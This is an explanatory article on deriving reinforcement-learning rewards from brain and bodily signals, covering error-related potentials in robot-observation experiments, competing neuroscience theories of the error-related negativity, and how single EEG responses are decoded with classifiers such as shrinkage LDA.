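# Brain and Physiological Signals as Reward for Learning Agents

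## How a bodily signal becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward, or a person supplies it by pressing a button or giving a rating. Since the late 2000s, some researchers, many of them from the field of brain-computer interfaces, have tried to derive it from bodily signals instead. A person watches the agent while sensors record the brain's electrical activity or blood flow, the sweat on the skin, or the pulse, and software converts the recording into the reward. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, call this intrinsic feedback to distinguish it from button presses and from social cues such as a frown. Others use the term implicit feedback, which covers any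 information that comes from a person's reactions rather than from an evaluation they were asked to give.

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues had a person wearing a cap of scalp electrodes watch a robot from half a metre away. A lamp marked the correct one of two targets, and the robot's arm swung left or right to choose between them. If it chose the wrong one, the observer's brain tended to produce a characteristic electrical response within about half a second, called the error-related potential (ErrP). When a computer detected an ErrP in the recording, the arm switched to the other target. A detected ErrP could instead lower the stored value that the robot's controller attaches to the choice it just made, so that the arm would make that choice less often. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm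 to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues had already built controllers of this kind for a cursor, a simulated arm and a real arm.

### States, actions and values

In the experiment by Iturrate and colleagues, the real arm could point at 13 positions on a transparent panel, each of which is a state in reinforcement learning terms. From each state, the arm could take up to four actions, a step left, right, up or down. After each step, the controller received a reward r of −1 if the software detected an ErrP and +1 if it did not. The observer knew which position was the target, but the controller was not told. It had to find a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy collects the largest sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between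 0 and 1.

To find that policy, the controller keeps a table of action values. The entry Q(s,a) is its running estimate of the discounted sum of rewards that will follow if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the method known as Q-learning revises one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ is the state the arm has just reached, and max Q(s′,a′) is the value of the best action available there. The term in brackets, called the temporal-difference error, is a new estimate minus the old one, where the new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of that best action. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this error that is added to the old estimate in the table.

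Iturrate and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.4 and started every entry at zero. If the arm steps left, away from the target, and the software detects an ErrP, the new value is 0 + 0.1 × [−1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0] = −0.1. The other moves from that position are still at zero, so they all now rank above "left". In the two-target scene, nothing follows the choice, so the γ term drops out, and a second detected error lowers the value from −0.1 to −0.19.

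Suppose that, later in a run, a move has a value of 0.5 and leads to a position whose best move is worth 0.6. If an error is detected, r is −1 and the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × [−1 + 0.24 − 0.5] = 0.374. If no error is detected, r is +1 and the new value is 0.574. The two results differ by α times the difference between +1 and −1, which is 0.2 regardless of the other numbers, so one misread brain response can shift the entry it updates by at most 0.2.

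A controller that always took the highest-valued action would never learn about the others. Iturrate and colleagues therefore started each run with only random moves and reduced their share in steps to 20 per cent.

Robots often learn from a sparse reward, which arrives only at a rare event such as finishing the job. The agent must then work out which of hundreds of earlier actions deserved the credit. An observer who reacts to every action removes much of that problem, provided each reaction comes quickly enough for the software to tell which action caused it.

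### What the sensors measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. These voltages come from many nerve cells receiving input at the same moment. EEG tracks them to the millisecond but locates their source poorly, and blinks, muscle tension and mains electricity contaminate the recording. When people watch a moving robot arm, their eyes follow it, and eye movements generate voltages too. If the erroneous moves all went left, software could learn to detect leftward glances instead of the brain's response to errors. Iturrate and colleagues checked for this by training the same kind of classifier to tell directions of movement apart, and it scored between 49 and 52 per cent, no better than chance. The signal could also reflect rarity, because brains respond to any unusual event and experimenters usually make errors rare. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga,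 Sobolewski and Millán, 2014), a review of the first decade of this work, reports that the response was smaller but still present when 40 or 50 per cent of actions were wrong, so rarity accounts for only part of it.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband to shine infrared light through the forehead. The amount that returns depends on how much oxygen the haemoglobin in the outer brain is carrying. Active tissue draws in oxygenated blood after a delay, which *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) puts at 5 to 7 seconds. Head movements and blood flow in the scalp contaminate the signal, but fNIRS locates activity better than EEG does and tolerates more movement. The delay is the main drawback for learning, because a robot that acts once a second will make five or more further moves before the blood responds to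 a given move.

Skin conductance rises when sweat glands become active, and people cannot control them voluntarily. *Impaired Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Autoimmune Limbic Encephalitis*, a clinical study, puts the typical delay at 1 to 3 seconds. The signal is hard to interpret because many things make people sweat. *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* traces the response to heat regulation, gross movement, fine motor control, emotion and attention, which all act on the same glands. The baseline differs between people and situations, and once the sweat ducts are full a further shock cannot raise the reading, as *The potential of Virtual Reality as anxiety management tool* explains.

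Heart rate also rises with arousal, since the same branch of the nervous system drives both, and *Driver Drowsiness Detection* lists it with sweating, breathing rate and blood pressure. Pulse volume is the change in the amount of blood in a fingertip with each beat, measured by a small light sensor. Arousal narrows the vessels and makes this change smaller. Both measures change over seconds. Breathing, posture and exertion also alter heart rate, and cold fingers or a moving hand alter the pulse wave. None of the bodily measures distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant arousal, so a rise may mean either alarm or delight at the robot's move.

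### The error response in someone who watches

A single ErrP is hard to see because the brain's background activity swamps it, so researchers average many repetitions. If the background varies randomly between repetitions, averaging reduces it by a factor equal to the square root of their number, so 100 repetitions leave a tenth of it. In interface work, researchers then subtract the average response to correct actions from the average response to errors and plot the difference as the ErrP.

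An observer's error-related potentials are less uniform than the textbook sketch, which has deflections near 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds after the wrong movement begins, strongest over the front and centre of the scalp. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) lists a positive peak at 200 milliseconds, a negative one at 260 and a positive one at 330 for people who watched a cursor, but only a positive peak at 300 and a negative one at 400 for people who watched robot arms. Iturrate and colleagues put their two main peaks at about 300 and 500. After reviewing the literature, Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues could not assign a fixed set of peaks to each kind of error, so software that searched for one standard shape would miss many of these signals.

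Psychologists use two narrower terms than "ErrP". The error-related negativity (ERN) is a negative deflection within about 100 milliseconds of a person's own wrong response, typically a hasty key press. The feedback-related negativity (FRN) comes about 250 milliseconds after a person sees feedback that an outcome was bad. A person observing a machine makes no key press, and the machine's visible movement serves as the feedback, so the timing is closer to the FRN's. In an experiment that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe, volunteers who watched another person make mistakes showed a negative peak at 252 milliseconds. Researchers estimate that all these responses originate in or near the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobes, though psychologists still argue about what they encode. Chavarriaga and colleagues acknowledge that using "ErrP" for the whole family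 is convenient for engineers but loosens the link with basic research.

### From the electrodes to a number

The first step is an event marker, because the software needs the time at which the observer saw the action to within milliseconds. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues fixed a push-button switch under the robot's arm, which opened the instant the arm left the table. They used the switch because they did not trust a software message for the timing.

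Next, the software filters the recording to remove slow drift and fast noise. Iturrate and colleagues kept frequencies from 1 to 10 hertz, while Salazar-Gomez and colleagues kept those from 1 to 80 hertz. Both groups also subtracted the average signal across all electrodes from each electrode's signal, which removes disturbances the electrodes share. The software then cuts out a time window, which in the study by Iturrate and colleagues ran from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the movement began. At 64 samples a second from each of eight electrodes, this window produced 312 numbers for every action of the arm.

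A decoder turns those numbers into a label or a probability. It is a classifier fitted beforehand to labelled examples from a calibration session, in which the person watches the machine make known mistakes, commonly in one action out of five. Iturrate and colleagues reduced the 312 numbers to about 36 informative ones per person and used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates two sets of examples. A decision then needs a threshold, and where to set it depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised √(0.7 × miss rate² + 0.3 × false-alarm rate²), giving misses more weight because an undetected robot error might injure someone. Their computer needed 800 milliseconds of recording and another 10 to 30 milliseconds to decide.

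Designers convert the decoded signal into a reward in different ways. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list schemes that give −1, −0.25 or 0 after a detected error and +1 otherwise. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses no threshold and sets the reward to 1 − p, where p is the decoder's probability that the observer perceived an error. A near-certain error (p = 0.95) then earns 0.05 and a doubtful one (p = 0.55) earns 0.45, whereas a −1/+1 scheme with a threshold of 0.5 would give −1 for both. However, the reward is never negative, so a robot receives a small reward even for actions that its observer dislikes. Kim and colleagues combine this term with task rewards for success and penalties for collisions, and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) likewise adds the decoded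 signal to a sparse task reward.

The stages are the same with fNIRS, but the windows are longer. Santaniello and colleagues cut the recording into overlapping windows of mostly 5 to 7 seconds and gave each one the label in effect at its end, so that the window covers the lag. A follow-up on robot learning, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used 4-second windows and left a proper treatment of the delay to future work.

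### Correcting an action and learning from it

The same decoder output can be used in three ways, and studies that look alike may use it differently. The oldest use is to undo the action just taken. For example, a cursor steps back, a spelling program deletes the last letter, or the robot arm in Salazar-Gomez and colleagues' study turns to the other target. These corrections don't affect later actions. However many times the observer had corrected the robot, it again picked at random on the next trial, with the same 70 per cent chance of being right.

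An error response can also be used to retrain another decoder. Many brain-computer interfaces translate imagined movement or attention into commands. If an ErrP follows a command, the system has probably chosen the wrong one, so it can relabel that stretch of recording and refit the decoder. Relabelling is easy when there are only two possible commands, because the user must have meant the other one. It is harder with more commands, because an ErrP doesn't indicate which of the others the user meant.

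When a system uses a decoded signal to correct single actions, a false alarm spoils a good action immediately but has no later effect. When the system learns from the signal as a reward, the same false alarm slightly shifts a stored value, and later observations may reverse the shift. Occasional mistakes therefore do less harm in learning, but consistent ones do more, because an agent whose decoder always misreads the same kind of action will learn the wrong behaviour and keep it.

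### The appeal, and what has to be true

Researchers give three reasons for using such a response as a reward. The response is automatic, so the observer doesn't have to stop to press a button or rate anything. EEG can detect it in under a second. And people who can neither speak nor move could in principle use it, which is the main motive for the 2026 study by Santaniello and colleagues. Some direct evidence supports this last reason. Chavarriaga and colleagues review work in which six people with severe motor disabilities, five of them with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, produced usable ErrPs. Automatic correction improved their spelling program, but by about half as much as for able-bodied people of the same age.

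Giving feedback through brain signals still takes some effort. Iturrate and colleagues told their twelve able-bodied volunteers to assess every movement of the device and to hold back blinks until the rest periods. Calibration took 25 minutes on average. A separate group rated the workload of watching the real arm at 47 out of 100 on a questionnaire, compared with 28 for the cursor. Attention also affects the signal. People who only monitor a device produce smaller error-related potentials (ErrPs) than people who control it, and an observer whose attention drifts gives a weaker signal. Errors can then go undetected, and the scheme Iturrate and colleagues used counts an undetected error as approval.

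The method's success depends on how reliably software can read the signal from a single response and on what that signal means. A single experiment seldom answers both questions. Textbook curves are clean because they average many responses; without averaging, reported accuracies mostly lie between 70 and 80 per cent. The meaning of the signal is uncertain because the labels used to fit a decoder usually come from the experimenter, who knows which moves were wrong, and not from the observer. In the 2026 study, Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record how far the robot departed from a near-optimal policy, and that they assume the participant would have judged it the same way. A participant who would rather see the arm take a longer path, well clear of the glasses on the table, may disagree with that policy at every step, and a decoder could reproduce the experimenter's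 labels perfectly without detecting the disagreement.

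## Laboratory experiments on what the error-related negativity encodes

In 1968 the Soviet neurophysiologist Natalia Bekhtereva described brain activity that accompanied mistakes and named it the error detector. About twenty years later two laboratories independently found such a signal in scalp recordings. Michael Falkenstein's group in Dortmund called it the error negativity, and William Gehring's group in the United States called it the error-related negativity (ERN), which is now the usual name. Both groups had volunteers make choices under time pressure and averaged the EEG over the trials with wrong choices. The averaged voltage dips sharply over the front and centre of the scalp. The dip starts as the muscles of the responding hand begin to contract and peaks about 80 milliseconds later.

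Much of this research uses the flanker task, which Barbara and Charles Eriksen published in 1974. A row of five letters flashes up, and the volunteer responds to the middle one, with one hand for H and the other for S. The outer letters either agree with it (HHHHH) or call for the other hand (SSHSS), and people in a hurry often follow them. Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, had 15 people do 4,800 trials each, with every row visible for 50 milliseconds. The negativity averaged 4.0 microvolts after wrong responses and 1.3 after correct ones. (These are negative voltages; the sizes given here leave out the minus sign.)

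Early explanations assumed that the brain compares a copy of the command it sent to the muscles with the command it should have sent, and that a mismatch produces the ERN. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, an article about people who oversee automated systems, gives the objection that similar waves follow correct responses, and also follow feedback, when there is no new command to compare.

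In 1997, Miltner, Braun and Coles asked volunteers to press a button when they thought one second had passed since a warning signal. A later stimulus told them whether the estimate was close enough. Feedback that it was not produced a negativity, whether the stimulus was a sound, a light or a touch. The press was already over, so neither the faulty movement nor an attempt to correct it could have caused this later wave, which is called the feedback-related negativity (FRN). The theories disagree about, among other things, whether the FRN and the ERN are the same signal at two different times.

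### Worse than expected

Holroyd and Coles took their explanation from recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys. When a monkey is still learning to press a lever at a green light, these cells fire in a burst as the reward arrives. Once it knows the task, they fire at the light instead. If the reward then fails to come, their firing drops below its usual rate at the moment the monkey would have received it. Several theorists had noticed that a known quantity in reinforcement learning behaves in the same way:

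δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the temporal-difference error from Q-learning, written for situations instead of actions. V(s) is the value the learner expected a moment ago, and V(s′) is the value it expects now. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

Holroyd and Coles proposed that a negative δ reaches the anterior cingulate cortex as a dip in dopamine. Dopamine normally inhibits certain motor neurons there, and the dip releases them from this inhibition, which produces the negativity at the scalp. They suggested that the region acts as a filter, selecting which of several competing parts of the brain controls movement, and that it learns from δ which one to select.

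The theory makes the unusual prediction that δ is large when a bad outcome first becomes certain. Suppose a person has learned that a picture calls for the left button, expects a reward of 0.8 on seeing it, and presses right by mistake. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, the value falls from 0.8 to perhaps −0.8, so δ is −1.6 at the press. When the penalty of −1 arrives, δ is only −1 − (−0.8) = −0.2. If the feedback is random, the press gives no information about the outcome, so the whole error of −1 comes with the penalty.

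To test this, they had 15 people respond to pictures by pressing one of two buttons. After each response, an image of a carrot or a lettuce showed whether the person had won or lost a cent. Each block of 300 trials used six new pictures. For two of them, one button always won. For another two, the outcome was random. Of the last two, one always won and the other always lost, whichever button the person pressed. The table gives the average difference between losing and winning trials, in microvolts.

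| Type of picture | Just after the press | About 250 ms after the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One button always wins | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Feedback is random | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Outcome is fixed whichever button is pressed | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The first two rows match the prediction. For the learnable pictures, the amount by which the response at the press exceeded the response at the feedback also grew within a block, from 2.1 microvolts in the first ten trials to 7.8 in the last ten. Even the random pictures produced some expectation, since a loss gave a larger difference if the same picture and button had led to a win the previous time (4.3 microvolts) than if they had led to a loss (3.0).

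The simulation matched the volunteers less well for pictures with a fixed outcome. In the simulation, both responses faded almost to zero by the end of a block, because the picture already determined the outcome. In the volunteers, they stayed at 3.1 microvolts after the press and 1.5 after the feedback. Holroyd and Coles suggested that the volunteers kept looking for a strategy when there was none, but acknowledged that the analysis might have created the effect by combining two different pictures.

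Later work mostly supports a link between the FRN and expectation. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* reviews evidence that the FRN shrinks as rewards get larger and as people expect them more. In *Feedback-related negativity codes prediction error but not behavioral adjustment*, volunteers chose between two patterns, one rewarded on 80 per cent of trials and the other on 20 per cent, and the patterns often swapped reward rates. The FRN varied with the prediction error but not with whether people then changed their behaviour. It may therefore reflect how disappointing an outcome was but not what people decide to do next.

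### Two responses at once

On a rival view, the ERN reflects conflict rather than an evaluation. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, argued that the anterior cingulate cortex responds to conflict, which they defined as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. They pointed out that the region is active in many tasks where people make no mistakes, such as naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, or thinking of a verb to go with a noun. In the verb task, the activity disappeared once people had practised the same nouns and returned with a new list.

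Their measure of conflict comes from John Hopfield's work on neural networks. For two responses with activations a₁ and a₂ that inhibit each other with strength w, it reduces to

conflict = w × a₁ × a₂

If either response is inactive, conflict is zero. With w = 1, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula has no term for reward or for whether the response was right.

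On this account, the ERN arises because people who respond quickly often do so before they have finished processing the letters. As processing continues, activation for the correct hand builds up, and both responses are briefly active. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) cites experiments by Patrick Rabbitt in which people often corrected an error within 20 milliseconds of making it, far too fast for them to have noticed it and decided to act. Gehring and Fencsik recorded muscle activity from both hands in 1999 and found that the ERN coincided with the period when the wrong and the correcting response overlapped. When Dehaene and colleagues made people wait two seconds before answering, errors produced no ERN, presumably because the competition between responses had ended by then.

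Critics of the conflict theory pointed out that flankers calling for the other hand create conflict even when the person answers correctly, so a negativity should follow those responses too, but several studies had failed to find one. Yeung and colleagues simulated the flanker task and found that on correct trials almost all the conflict came before the response, because the competition between the two responses was settled by the time the hand moved. They therefore looked at an earlier negative wave, the N2, and reported that the results of a new experiment matched their predictions. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* describes mixed results in the years that followed, although it counts the small negativity on difficult correct trials among the best arguments for the theory.

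The simulation also dealt with a second objection, that the ERN is larger after errors on rows with matching flankers than on rows with conflicting ones. The ERN's size depends on how strongly the correct response is activated after the error. *Monitoring of language selection errors in switching* explains that matching flankers all support the correct response, so it becomes more active and conflicts more strongly with the wrong response already under way.

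### An experiment that fits every theory

In Holroyd and Coles's flanker experiment, one of the two middle letters appeared on 80 per cent of trials, so people got into the habit of giving that letter's response. When the common letter had conflicting flankers, they were right on 94 per cent of trials, and their errors produced a negativity of 9.2 microvolts. When the rare letter had conflicting flankers, they were right on only 31 per cent of trials, and errors produced a negativity of 3.3 microvolts. When the rare letter had matching flankers, the figures were 61 per cent and 4.5 microvolts.

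The prediction-error theory readily explains this, since an error falls further below expectation when success seemed likely. However, Holroyd and Coles had expected conflicting flankers to make the ERN smaller, and they built the simulation after seeing that they were wrong. The conflict theory also explains the effect. People have already prepared the response to the common letter, so it becomes strongly active after an error, and Yeung and colleagues reproduced the effect in their own model. *Monitoring of language selection errors in switching* found a similar pattern in bilingual speakers, whose errors gave a larger ERN effect when they switched from their first language into their second, the direction in which they made fewer errors.

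Another, simpler interpretation is that the signal marks a rare event. Only 6 per cent of responses were wrong on the easiest of the three kinds of trial.

### Surprise, whether good or bad

William Alexander and Joshua Brown turned that reading into a theory in 2011. In their model the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, learns how likely each possible outcome of an action is, and it responds most when a predicted outcome fails to occur. In simplified form, for each outcome i,

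surpriseᵢ = max(0, Pᵢ − Oᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the predicted probability and Oᵢ is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. If success had a probability of 0.9 and the person fails, the missing success contributes 0.9. If failure had a probability of 0.9 and the person succeeds, the missing failure contributes just as much. The formula takes no account of which outcome the person wanted.

*On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* describes a related model, the reward value and prediction model, which also predicts that ordinary errors produce a larger wave than correct responses only because experiments usually make errors rare. The ordering should change when errors are common. The article cites one experiment whose results agree with this and a later test that supported the model. In the hardest condition of the flanker experiment, where people were wrong on more than two-thirds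 of trials, a pure surprise signal should have been larger after correct responses than after errors.

Unexpected good feedback distinguishes the theories more clearly, because it can't produce a negative prediction error but should produce a surprise signal. In 2012, Ferdinand and colleagues separated how good the feedback was from how unexpected it was, and found an FRN after both unexpected good feedback and unexpected bad feedback. In 2013, Talmi and colleagues tested pain as well as money. The voltage was more negative when an expected reward failed to arrive than when an unexpected reward came, as the prediction-error theory requires. But it was also more negative when expected pain failed to arrive than when unexpected pain came. Being spared pain is a good outcome, so a measure of value should have shown the opposite pattern. Talmi and colleagues concluded that the FRN marks the absence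 of something that mattered, whether pleasant or not.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Sambrook and Goslin supported the older theory. Because laboratories measure the FRN in different ways, they measured and averaged the published waveforms instead of using the published effect sizes. The FRN responded to both the size and the likelihood of rewards as a reward prediction error should. They also found strong effects of unsigned prediction error, meaning surprise in either direction, across much of the rest of the waveform.

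The two kinds of result can both be right, because an electrode records a sum of overlapping waves. Many researchers subtract the average response to bad outcomes from the average response to equally rare good ones, which cancels any surprise the two share and leaves only what depends on value. The raw negativity after a rare outcome reflects both surprise and value. This explains the result for unexpected good feedback better than the pain result, since Talmi and colleagues also compared two unexpected outcomes.

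### Missing the goal without missing the target

If any violated expectation produces an FRN, then a person whose hand ends up slightly off course should show one even if nothing bad follows. Palidis, Cashaback and Gribble (2019), in *Neural signatures of reward and sensory error feedback processing in motor learning*, tested this with 20 people who held the handle of a robotic arm and reached for a target 14 centimetres away. A screen hid their arm, and they received feedback only after the movement had stopped.

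In one task, volunteers reached for a target without ever seeing where their hand ended up. The target turned green for a hit, which earned money, or red for a miss. The computer secretly favoured reaches to one side of the person's recent average. In half the blocks, it rewarded every reach on that side and 30 per cent of the others. In the other half, it rewarded 70 per cent of reaches on that side and none of the others. People learned from this feedback, and their average reach direction differed by 5.5 degrees between blocks that favoured opposite sides.

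In the other task, a cursor showed where the hand had stopped, but on a random half of the trials the computer rotated its position by 0.75 or 1.5 degrees. The target was about 10 degrees wide, so the cursor nearly always landed inside it and the person still earned the money. The error clearly registered, because the next reach compensated for about half of the rotation.

With reward feedback, responses to hits and misses differed by 5.3 microvolts when the outcome was common for that block and by 7.1 when it was rarer. The rotations produced differences of 0.2 and 0.3 microvolts in the wrong direction, both indistinguishable from zero. Even the least accurate reaches in the rotation task produced no reliable FRN compared with the most accurate.

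This counts against the idea that any mismatch between expectation and outcome is enough to produce an FRN, but a rotation of 1.5 degrees shifts the cursor by less than 4 millimetres and may have been too small to surprise the volunteers. Palidis and colleagues raise this possibility because a 2018 study by Savoie and colleagues used rotations of 45 degrees and did find a negativity resembling the FRN. They also suggest that this wave may have been an N2, since the volunteers in that study had to suppress the urge to reach straight at the target. The results do not prove the prediction-error theory either, because the difference between common and rare outcomes fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056) and nobody measured what the volunteers expected.

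Unlike the wave described above, which depended on success, the P300 grew with surprise. The P300 is a positive deflection that peaks between about 250 and 500 milliseconds after an event, further back on the head. It was larger after rare feedback, whether good or bad, and larger after the 1.5-degree rotation than after none. People with a larger P300 also corrected more of the rotation.

### Someone who has made no response

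The first clear evidence that people produce an error signal when they watch a mistake without responding themselves, as they would when watching a robot, came from people watching other people. In 2004, van Schie and colleagues had volunteers do a flanker-type task and also watch someone else do it. Observed errors produced a negativity over the medial frontal cortex at about 250 milliseconds, later than the ERN after a person's own mistake. Activity over the motor cortex also depended on whether the observed response was correct, which suggests that the observers were to some extent simulating the movement.

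The conflict theory has the most difficulty here. Yeung and colleagues modelled only the wave that follows a person's own response, not the one that follows feedback. Others have extended the theory to feedback by proposing that negative feedback activates a different response. The motor activity that van Schie and colleagues found could extend it to observers in a similar way, because someone who silently prepares "left" while watching another person press "right" has two competing responses. This explanation is harder to apply to the volunteers of Salazar-Gomez and colleagues. A lamp had already shown them the correct target, they had no choice to make, and they would not have moved the way the robot's arm does. Botvinick and colleagues allow that conflict can arise at other levels, such as perception, but they modelled only conflict between responses.

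The model that Holroyd and Coles published computes the size of the negativity as the prediction error δ multiplied by an eligibility trace, a number that records how recently the person acted. The trace is zero before the response, 1 at the response and 0.42 from then until the feedback. An observer never responds, so the trace stays at zero and the model as written predicts no negativity, however badly the robot behaves. Prediction errors themselves seem to need no response, since a dopamine cell will react to a light. To cover observers, the theory has to drop the trace or suppose that people treat a watched action partly as their own. Either change would be modest, and Miltner's experiment had already shown that the negativity can occur well after the movement is over, but neither change was part of the theory that the 2002 experiments tested.

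The surprise theory is the easiest to extend to people watching a machine. Alexander and Brown wrote it for the outcomes of a person's own actions, but an observer can also form expectations about a machine's next move. If the machine is wrong half the time, right and wrong moves should be equally surprising, and the observer's brain should respond to both in the same way. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the difference in response gets smaller but remains, which surprise alone doesn't explain. Observers may go on expecting a machine to work even when it often doesn't, or part of their response may depend on whether the move was good.

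### What an agent would learn from each

If the signal measured conflict, it would be a poor reward. It would be strongest when two options seemed about equally good to the observer, and an agent trained to avoid it would learn to stay away from close decisions, including ones it got right. A robot could still use it to decide when to slow down or ask for help.

A signed prediction error is much closer to what an agent needs, but it differs from the reward r that the agent's learning rule takes as input because it also includes the change in the observer's expectations. Over a whole run, these changes largely cancel. If γ = 1 and the observer expects no further reward at the end, the prediction errors add up to the total reward minus what the observer expected at the start. An agent that maximised this sum would still be maximising reward as the observer sees it. However, the changes cancel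 only if both positive and negative prediction errors are included, and a decoder that detects only mistakes supplies just the negative ones. A robot that raises the observer's expectations and then disappoints them is therefore penalised for the disappointment without having been rewarded for the earlier rise.

Expectations also change as the observer gets to know the agent. Suppose a right move is worth +1 and a wrong one −1, and the observer has learned how often the agent goes wrong. The two theories then give these responses:

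| Share of wrong moves | δ after a wrong move | δ after a right move | Surprise after a wrong move | Surprise after a right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.6 | +0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | −0.4 | +1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the prediction-error theory is right, a decoder calibrated at the usual error rate of about 20 per cent would have a natural threshold of −0.6, halfway between −1.6 for errors and +0.4 for correct moves. This decoder would miss every error by a beginner that is wrong 80 per cent of the time, because those errors would produce a value of −0.4, which is above the threshold. If the surprise theory is right, the decoder would do worse, labelling wrong moves as right and right moves as errors. Real observers may not adjust their expectations so completely, especially when they know the target and want the agent to reach it. But an agent that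 learns from scratch makes most of its mistakes early on, when it most needs correct labels.

The size of the response also depends on how much the person cares. In Gehring's early work, the ERN grew when payments rewarded accuracy over speed, and *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring* describes a family of theories that explain the wave through emotion and motivation. An anxious volunteer may therefore respond more strongly than a bored one to the same mistake by a robot, and the difference between their responses is a poor measure of how bad the mistake was.

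Decoders don't isolate any one of these components. The time window that Iturrate and colleagues used covers the periods of both the FRN, which may distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, and the P300, which grows with rare events whether they are good or bad. A classifier fitted to rare errors and common correct moves will use whatever separates the two, and surprise separates them about as well as disapproval does. If the robot finds a clever shortcut that its observer has never seen, the decoder may classify it as an error.

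## How accurately single responses can be decoded

A robot makes each wrong move only once, so a decoder that rewards or punishes the move has to judge it from a single response. Other brain-computer interfaces can usually avoid this. Spelling programs, for example, flash the same letters repeatedly because a P300 is very difficult to detect in one response (*Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller*).

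### Why one response is hard to read

The brain's background activity is larger than its response to a single event. In *Single-Trial Analysis and Classification of ERP Components*, Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues analysed recordings from a spelling program. The average response at the top of the head was a few microvolts, but single responses varied around it with a standard deviation of 6.7 to 9 microvolts.

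Suppose the average responses to right and wrong moves differ by 5 microvolts, and single responses vary around each average with a standard deviation of 8 microvolts. If the variation is normally distributed, the best threshold, halfway between the averages, classifies only 62 per cent of responses correctly. To reach 80 per cent, the averages would have to be 1.7 standard deviations apart instead of 0.6. Decoders increase the separation by combining measurements from many electrodes and moments. If the noise in each were independent, about seven such measurements would be enough. However, the noise is similar at neighbouring electrodes and in successive samples from one electrode, so each extra measurement adds less.

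The timing of the response varies too. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list two experiments, each with 15 people, in which a cursor sometimes stopped following its user's commands. The main positive peak came 354 milliseconds after the fault in one experiment and 404 in the other. The delay also changes from trial to trial in the same person, partly with attention. Much of the error response is slow waves of roughly 4 to 8 hertz. If a decoder is set to detect a 5-hertz wave at a fixed time, a delay of 50 milliseconds reduces the match to zero, and a delay of 100 milliseconds puts a trough where the peak should be.

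Eye and muscle activity also overlap the response. Filtering out high frequencies removes most of the muscle activity, but not eye movements and blinks, which produce slow voltages in the same frequency range as the ErrP.

### How decoders combine the measurements

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is among the most common methods in the 2014 review by Chavarriaga and colleagues. It treats each response as a list x of voltages, one for every chosen electrode and moment. From the calibration data, the software computes the average list for correct moves, μ₁, and for errors, μ₂. It also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each voltage varies and how closely each pair varies together. The weights are

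w = Σ⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁)

and the decoder labels a new response an error if w·x + b is above zero, where b sets the threshold. The difference μ₂ − μ₁ favours measurements on which the two classes differ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of noisy measurements and uses the correlations between them to cancel noise they share.

No other classifier can do better if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance and the software knows these distributions exactly. In practice it has to estimate them. Blankertz and colleagues used 55 electrodes and seven time intervals, which gave 385 numbers per response and about 74,000 covariances to estimate from 750 responses. Ordinary LDA misclassified 25 per cent of the test responses. They then replaced the estimated matrix with

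(1 − γ)Σ + γνI

where ν is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and γ is a number between 0 and 1. This technique, called shrinkage, pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix in which all measurements are equally noisy and unrelated. It reduced the error to 4 per cent. The gain is for one person watching flashing symbols, which produce a clearer signal than a robot's mistakes usually do.

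A spatial filter is a weighted sum of the electrode readings, computed at every moment. The weights can look strange because an electrode that carries none of the signal can still improve decoding, as Blankertz and colleagues showed in a simulation. A classifier using two electrodes near the top of the head, which carried the signal, made 15 per cent errors. When a rhythm from the back of the head leaked into both, the error rose to 37 per cent. Adding an electrode at the back, which carried no signal, reduced it to 16 per cent because the classifier could subtract the rhythm. A widely used method called xDAWN chooses the weights that make the evoked response as large as possible relative to the whole recording. It typically replaces dozens of electrodes with a handful of combined channels.

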